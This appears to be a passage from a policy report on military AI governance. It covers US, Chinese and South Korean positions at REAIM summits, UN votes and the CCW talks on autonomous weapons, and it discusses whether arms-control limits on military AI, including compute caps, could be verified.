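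At the same summit the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. Nearly 60 states, including South Korea, had endorsed it by late 2024, but China had not. Endorsing states say they will:

- review new weapons for legality
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses
- train operators not to trust the software too much
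- test systems throughout their service life
- keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, so the declaration asked little of the Pentagon that it had not already asked of itself.

A state's conduct is hard to measure against the declaration. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's testing staff made it harder to keep the promise to test, but they did not clearly break that promise, because the declaration sets no minimum.

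South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed its "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not endorse it. The blueprint was more specific than the call to action. It mentioned keeping AI from helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction and keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons use.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final text. South Korea signed, but neither the United States nor China did. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma and feared accepting tighter limits than their adversaries. That fear may explain why some states did not sign, but it explains the American decision less well, because the text was voluntary and the United States had signed similar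 texts in The Hague and Seoul. The change of administration in Washington probably mattered more.

South Korea has signed all three REAIM texts. The summits give it, as a middle power, some influence over rules that larger states would otherwise write. It has given up little by signing, since none of the texts would stop it from automating missile defence or building the Hanwha weapon that releases attack drones in flight.

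### Human control of nuclear weapons

The first version of the American declaration, in February 2023, included a call for states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The November version omitted this, but Seoul's 2024 blueprint included similar language.

President Biden and Xi Jinping then made a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. It is a political commitment that defines no terms, but it was the first time the two countries had said this together.

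Leaders could keep the Lima promise and still act on a false alarm from warning software. The Seoul wording goes further because it also covers "informing" the decision, which warning software does when it reports an attack.

In 2025 Mexico proposed an even broader General Assembly resolution. The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system and urges nuclear-armed states to publish national policies that put this into practice. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted it by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. The full Assembly passed it in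 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Neither China nor South Korea voted against it.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of both informing and executing nuclear decisions, so the American vote does not show that Washington wants computers to launch missiles. The resolution differed from that promise mainly in that it came from other states and asked nuclear powers to publish their policies.

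### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Austria introduced the first resolution with 43 other states, and *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that the United States voted for it while China abstained. The table combines committee votes for 2023 and 2026 with full Assembly votes for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figures come from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the 2025 total from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

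| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained | For |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Abstained | For |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | For |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Abstained | Probably for |

Support has barely changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2024 resolution set up discussions in New York, while the 2026 one urges states to negotiate rules. The United States voted against the 2026 resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Excélsior names only three of the nine abstainers, so South Korea's vote is inferred from its earlier votes.

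The Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored a separate resolution on military AI in general since 2024. The United States supported it in 2024 but opposed it in 2025, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China did not vote against it that year. The American delegation said the resolution could lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

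The 2025 resolution set no rules for any army. Its main practical result was an "informal exchange" in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, where states and non-governmental organisations discussed the risks and opportunities of military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. The American objection therefore makes sense only as a worry about what the meetings might lead to. That worry has some basis, since the talks on autonomous weapons also began as informal discussions and have moved towards a possible treaty.

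In early November 2026 the South Korean government announced that the United Nations had adopted the Seoul-led resolution on military AI for a third year. Its article, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), calls it the UN's only resolution on the subject, which overlooks Mexico's.

The US government is more comfortable with forums that cannot write rules. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, set up a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, said all five major nuclear powers had helped pay for it. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that the centre planned to open a forum on military AI in October, but that Geiss was vague about what it would do. Its guidelines for companies will be voluntary.

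### Two more years in Geneva

A treaty would most likely come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, or LAWS, since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In early September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons and sets out elements of a possible instrument. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) credited the Dutch chair with bringing 128 states to consensus. That is the convention's whole membership, so the figure means that no member blocked the text, not that 128 governments argued for new rules.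 The experts left open whether the instrument would be binding.

The CCW's review conference, held from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African states, had asked for binding rules in September. In early October the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted the work done in one year.

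During the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of one, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were members, they made up about three quarters of the convention. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

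The 98 states at the conference cannot be compared directly with the 163 that had voted in New York three weeks earlier. The convention has 128 members, so at least 35 of the 163 do not belong to it. The New York resolution also urged states to negotiate rules, which a government could support without promising to accept a binding treaty.

The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so members chose "develop". The change may matter less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. Unlike that mandate, however, the one on autonomous weapons does not name a convention as the goal. The experts can recommend a binding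 protocol, according to Anews, but any member can refuse it in 2028.

The timetable is closer to the one year that campaigners wanted than to the five the United States wanted. The conference only postponed the argument over legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments are fair, because the members have agreed for the first time to draft something but can still end up with another voluntary text.

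Procedural disputes also stopped the conference from reviewing how members apply the convention's existing protocols. Before it opened, Russia had been trying to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Because the conference needs every member's consent, it can stall over a war unrelated to the weapon under discussion.

China and South Korea accepted the mandate, which was adopted by consensus, but news reports do not describe either as leading one of the camps. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China practises calculated ambiguity, since it favours a binding instrument only "when the conditions have matured". This lets Beijing sound more willing than Washington without committing to a date.

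South Korea stands between the United States and the treaty's supporters. It has voted for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, but in Geneva in 2023 it joined the United States, Japan, Britain, Australia and Canada in proposing draft articles that relied on the existing laws of war. The articles would have banned weapons designed to attack civilians and weapons whose effects cannot be limited, both of which are already illegal to use.

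### What China would ban

China said in April 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. A paper that it submitted to the Geneva experts that year explains what it meant. A weapon would have to meet all five of these conditions:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes in or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
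- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions and the target.
- It learns on its own and can develop beyond what people expected.

Hardly any weapon that an army would want meets all of the conditions. The Harpy looks only for radar signals and does not learn, so it does not meet the last two. A swarm that chose its own targets would fall outside the ban if its operators could order it to stop. A manufacturer could exempt almost any weapon by adding an off switch, even one that the enemy could easily jam.

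The fourth condition narrows the ban further, since a weapon that attacks regardless of its target already breaks the laws of war. In 2022 China described weapons that meet the five conditions as "unacceptable" and argued that states could keep "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control. It did not say how much control that requires. The Chinese proposal, like the 2023 draft articles that the United States and South Korea supported, would mainly ban what is already illegal.

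A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets without approval would also cover the Phalanx naval gun, whose targets arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Major navies would not accept that, which is a serious argument for a narrow definition. But states can solve the problem without a definition as narrow as China's. The ICRC proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest. Under that proposal, a drone that hunts soldiers would be banned, but a Phalanx firing at missiles could remain legal with restrictions.

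The September text describes autonomous weapons for discussion and does not commit China to banning everything it describes. When the experts start sorting out which weapons to ban and which to regulate, China can still argue for its five conditions.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, announced two results. The first is a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The second is a communication channel for SI incidents.

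The fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system could cover an AI model that breaks into another country's networks, but it is unclear whether it would cover a drone that attacks the wrong ship.

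A communication channel also helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the American coast, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, although their ministries had a telephone link.

The U.S. and Chinese governments described the September agreement differently. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which is less than adopting it. China's statement called the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference could matter in practice if Chinese officials take "super intelligence" to mean only AI far beyond today's and American officials use it for any AI.

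A larger difference followed the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that SI makes. He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

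The Chinese account is more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The two accounts are compatible, but Bessent described a promise about military AI that both men had accepted, while Xinhua reported a proposal by Xi that didn't mention armed forces.

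Even by Bessent's account, neither army would clearly have to change anything. A commander who launches a swarm and lets it pick its targets is "involved" in the decision. "Major" is undefined, so each side could decide that a single drone strike, or the defence of one ship, is too small to count. The Pentagon could also say that Directive 3000.09 already satisfies the understanding.

The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement of 2024, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is much less well documented. In 2024 both governments put the commitment in writing, in nearly the same terms. An American official trying to hold China to the 2026 understanding could cite only a television interview with the US treasury secretary.

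Beijing would give up the most by applying the promise to weapons that have to keep working after the United States cuts their communications, but Bessent's wording doesn't make clear whether the promise covers those weapons.

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Geneva conference ended without the binding mandate that the United States had opposed. Washington is willing to discuss limits on military AI with China, but it does not want a body of 128 states to write them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

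### Where the three states stand

In the table, "political" means that a state has made a public promise without legal force.

| Agreement | Date | Legal force | United States | China | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Political | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised November 2023 | Political | Wrote it | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
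| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | Political | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use | November 2024 | Political | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | Recommendation | Against | Not against | Not against |
| UN resolution on military AI | December 2025 | Recommendation | Against | Not against | Sponsor |
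| REAIM text, A Coruña | February 2026 | Political | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Political | Agreed | Agreed, under another name | Not a party |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, committee vote | October 2026 | Recommendation | Against | Abstained | Probably for |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | 19 November 2026 | Spoken only | Described by Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general | Not a party |
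| CCW mandate to develop an instrument | 21 November 2026 | Instrument's force undecided | Accepted, but opposes binding rules | Accepted, favours binding rules at some later time | Accepted |

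## Whether restraint agreements can be verified and kept

No agreement that Washington, Beijing and Seoul have reached on military AI lets one government check what another is doing. Without such verification, a state may assume its rival is cheating and stop complying itself. Inspecting most military AI would be difficult and could give the inspecting state a military advantage. A few limits could still hold, because violations would either be visible or bring little benefit.

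### What an inspector could see

Arms inspectors usually measure something physical. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they measured neutrons from the warheads, since the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 only one.

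Software gives off no physical signal that inspectors could detect, so a government that promised to destroy a targeting model could delete it in front of them and keep a copy on a drive in a safe. Civilian and military AI work also look alike. Nuclear inspectors can tell fuel for a power station from uranium for a bomb by its enrichment, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace of whether its chips had done permitted or prohibited work. A wide ban would also restrict valuable civilian uses, which Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states don't want to lose when they limit a military technology.

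Even a thorough inspection could be out of date within hours. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, warn that a state could update its software after inspectors left, much more easily than it could build more missiles. A single setting may determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval, so an army could keep the approval step in peacetime and remove it from thousands of drones on the first day of a war.

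### The danger of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit their arms because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn how to attack the state they inspect. Both sides should otherwise want a deal, since they could keep the same balance of power and save money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why deals are rare, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

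In their model, inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. The condition for deterring secret cheating is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is what a state expects to gain by arming secretly for one period. λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, G is how much better off the state would then be than if the deal had collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what it risks losing. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. δ is slightly below 1 because the next period counts for a little less than this one.

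Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 2, G is 8 and k is 0.1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need to detect about 27 per cent of such efforts. If the chance is 20 per cent, they need to detect 68 per cent. An army can load new software much faster than it can build a warship, so an agreement on software needs very good monitoring.

The trade-off between proving compliance and protecting security was severe for Iraq. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have exposed his security arrangements. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because nobody could hide a ship that took years to build. They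 failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could produce. Negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eased the trade-off with a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others.

A treaty might allow drone swarms only if an operator approves each attack. To check that a Chinese swarm complied, American inspectors would have to run its software. They would learn which shapes and heat patterns it attacks, what it ignores and how it behaves when jamming cuts its radio link. American engineers could then design decoys that worked against every drone with that software. Inspecting a missile silo, by contrast, mostly endangers that one silo. China could retrain the software after the visit, but then the inspectors would no longer know how it behaved.

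An equivalent of the INF sensor would check only one thing, such as whether the weapon can fire without an approval signal. Building the approval step into a tamper-proof chip might allow this, though nobody has shown that such a chip would withstand an army determined to get around it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) finds that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier, because the information it collects can also be used for other purposes.

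### Why the ban on gas held and the limits on bombing failed

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of arms control has depended on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want one when a weapon seems more horrible than useful and they fear that the enemy will retaliate in kind. A limit is workable when the line is clear, armies can obey it in battle, violations are visible and only a few states need to agree.

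Poison gas in the Second World War meets most of these conditions. The main powers in Europe all held large stocks of it and hardly used it in battle, even while they destroyed each other's cities. "No gas" was a simple rule, and leaders could enforce it by keeping the stocks under central control. They also expected that using gas would bring retaliation and little military benefit. Treaties had banned gas before the First World War too, and armies used it anyway, so legal force doesn't explain why they held back in the Second. Japan did use gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust, but neither country faced retaliation in kind.

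Restraint in bombing cities failed in the same war. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany soon bombed Warsaw, since Poland could hardly retaliate. Britain and Germany were more careful with each other for almost a year. But the rule allowed attacks on factories and railways, which stood in or near cities, and crews flying at night could not hit them accurately. On 24 August 1940 German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

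The gas case is weaker support for AI agreements than it looks, because armies gave up a weapon they didn't think would win the war. Useful weapons are harder to limit, but it can be done. Scharre and Lamberth point to the American and Soviet missile treaties, whose complicated rules worked because only two states had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. A rule of "no AI" could never be a clear line, and they compare it to states promising in the 1890s to fight without industrial technology.

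Agreements with inspections can also end, because inspection can expose cheating but can't stop a government from deciding it no longer wants the deal. The INF inspections stopped in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Five possible limits

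| Limit | What a rival could check | What cheating would gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Published procedures, and exercises if invited | Little for launch itself, more for warning software |
| No attacks on command networks | Intrusions that the victim discovers | A great deal at the start of a war |
| No autonomous weapons against people | Wreckage, video and records after an attack | A great deal where jamming cuts radio links |
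| Notification of incidents | Whether a message followed an incident that both sides saw | Little, mainly hiding an embarrassing fault |
| A cap on training compute | Large data centres, chip factories and sales records | A better frontier model, but little for most weapons |

A computer with authority to launch nuclear missiles looks like any other computer in a bunker, and no government would let a rival examine it. But secret automation has little value as a deterrent, because a rival can't fear a system it doesn't know about. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept quiet about Perimeter, a 1980s system designed to pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act. Governments would be more tempted to cheat on warning software, where AI could save minutes while a person still formally gave the launch order.

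A ban on attacking command networks would contradict the PLA's doctrine of system destruction warfare, which relies on such attacks. American planners would probably not give them up either. A ban covering only nuclear command would restrict less, but some of the same satellites and cables carry ordinary military orders. A spy who breaks in to read messages may leave the same traces as one preparing to shut the network down. Publishing the evidence would show the intruder how it was caught, a problem Coe and Vaynman call a disclosure dilemma. Separating nuclear networks from the rest would reduce the danger whether or not the rival kept its word.

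Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that states worried about swarms hunting people could ban all small armed drones, because inspectors can see a drone but not its software. Ukraine has since made such drones by the million, and few armies would now give them up. A narrower ban on autonomous attacks against people would be hard to police in battle. Soldiers knew when the enemy was using gas, but someone attacked by a drone can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Armies could keep sealed records of each operator's approval and open them after a disputed attack, but the records wouldn't show whether the operator had time to think.

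Incident notification needs the least inspection, because both sides often see the incident. American and Soviet warships used to harass and sometimes collide with each other at sea. In 1972 the two governments agreed on rules for manoeuvring and on regular meetings for the navies to discuss complaints. The agreement had no inspectors and outlasted the Soviet Union. Scharre and Lamberth propose similar rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels and signal before using force. A government could still call a deliberate attack a malfunction, but that excuse would become less believable each time.

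Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into monitoring declared data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically possible, since inspectors can cut a site's power and only a few companies make the essential parts. Finding hidden chips is much harder. The research group Epoch AI, looking only for large sites, has located data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It also traced chips to the companies that own them, but could not identify the owners of hundreds of thousands to millions.

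Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A hidden site near the limit of detection could therefore train a model at the level of early 2023, or a better one with newer methods, but not one that matches today's best. Some researchers worry that states could hide larger sites at sea. It remains unclear whether underwater centres could be big enough to train frontier models (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026).

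*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could check one another at declared sites: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but they depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Unless much more research is done, states could probably evade the technical methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

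A compute cap gives inspectors more to measure than the other four limits do, but it covers little of what armies use. Baker and colleagues address projects that use thousands of chips for months. The PLA laboratory that wanted DeepSeek and Qwen asked for sixteen chips, and a drone's image recognition needs less computing than a frontier model does. A cap could slow the development of the best general-purpose models without stopping either army from building autonomous weapons.

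### Restraint without verification

American sceptics argue that unverified restraint gives the rival the lead. NIPP (2026), a US policy institute, doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider essential. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is the greater risk rests on a similar fear. Baker and colleagues quote a US legislator who warned that regulating AI too aggressively would mean "ceding ground to China". They also report a Chinese view that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", so politicians in each country use the other country as a reason not to slow down.

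Biological weapons are the sceptics' best example. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the 1972 treaty banning them had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it while building a huge secret programme that lasted into the 1990s. But the United States lost little military strength by giving up biological weapons, because it had doubted their value and still had nuclear ones. It could tolerate an unverified ban because cheating brought no decisive advantage.

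Some restraint would benefit a country even if its rival never returned it. For example, an army might have to choose between fielding a targeting system now, with a 30 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, and testing it for six months to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If a working system in a war is worth 100, a faulty one −50 and no system 0, the untested system is worth 55 on average. The tested one is worth 92.5 on average if war begins after the tests and nothing if it begins during them. Testing is therefore better unless the army thinks that a war during the system's service life would have more than about a 40 per cent chance of starting in those first six months. A rival's decision to skip its own tests doesn't change the calculation unless it makes an early war more likely.

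Other kinds of restraint do put an army at a disadvantage. If one army requires a person to approve each attack and its rival doesn't, it may lose drones to jamming that its rival's drones survive. The sceptics are right that a promise alone is fragile for limits like this. A government can reduce the risk by making its promise conditional. Many states ratified the 1925 ban on gas while declaring that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. The United States could announce that it will keep a person in the decision to attack people unless an opponent stops doing so. It would still have to detect when an opponent had stopped, which is hard with software.

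Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technology instead of limiting its development. This fits the evidence on AI fairly well. Notification, separate nuclear networks and careful testing leave both armies free to compete, and they help somewhat even if the other side cheats.

### What South Korea can influence

South Korea's strongest technical position is in high-bandwidth memory, where the American company Micron is the only large rival to SK hynix and Samsung. An H100 uses five stacks of this memory, so a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 50,000 stacks. The memory makers don't know where the finished processors go, but they do know how many stacks each chip company buys. Their sales records could help inspectors estimate how many processors exist and compare that estimate with the number states declare.

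Seoul could offer those records and open its factories to inspectors more easily than it could force an agreement by refusing to sell memory chips. The chips are one of its main exports, and Micron and Chinese manufacturers would gain if it stopped selling them. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced memory to China since December 2024, including some Korean-made memory, so Washington controls some of the sales Seoul could withhold. If Beijing saw inspections in South Korea as another American restriction, it could retaliate against South Korean companies as it did over THAAD.

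South Korea can convene other states to write rules without the great powers, but the mine ban shows the limits of doing so. Canada led the campaign for that treaty in 1997, and most countries joined. The United States, China and Russia did not, and neither did South Korea, which relies on mines along its border with the North. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, have left the treaty since late 2025. A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way. South Korea could use its sponsorship of UN talks to seek something more modest, such as a common definition of a military AI incident, which the US–China channel still lacks.

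South Korea and the United States could test verification within their alliance before anyone asks rivals to accept it. Their forces already share a headquarters, so inspecting each other's systems would expose less than letting an enemy inspect them. They could keep sealed records of who approved each AI-assisted strike and test in exercises whether anyone can falsify them. The Pentagon might refuse, since it guards Maven's data even from allies. But Seoul will have a stronger claim to such records once a South Korean general commands the combined force and has to answer for its strikes.
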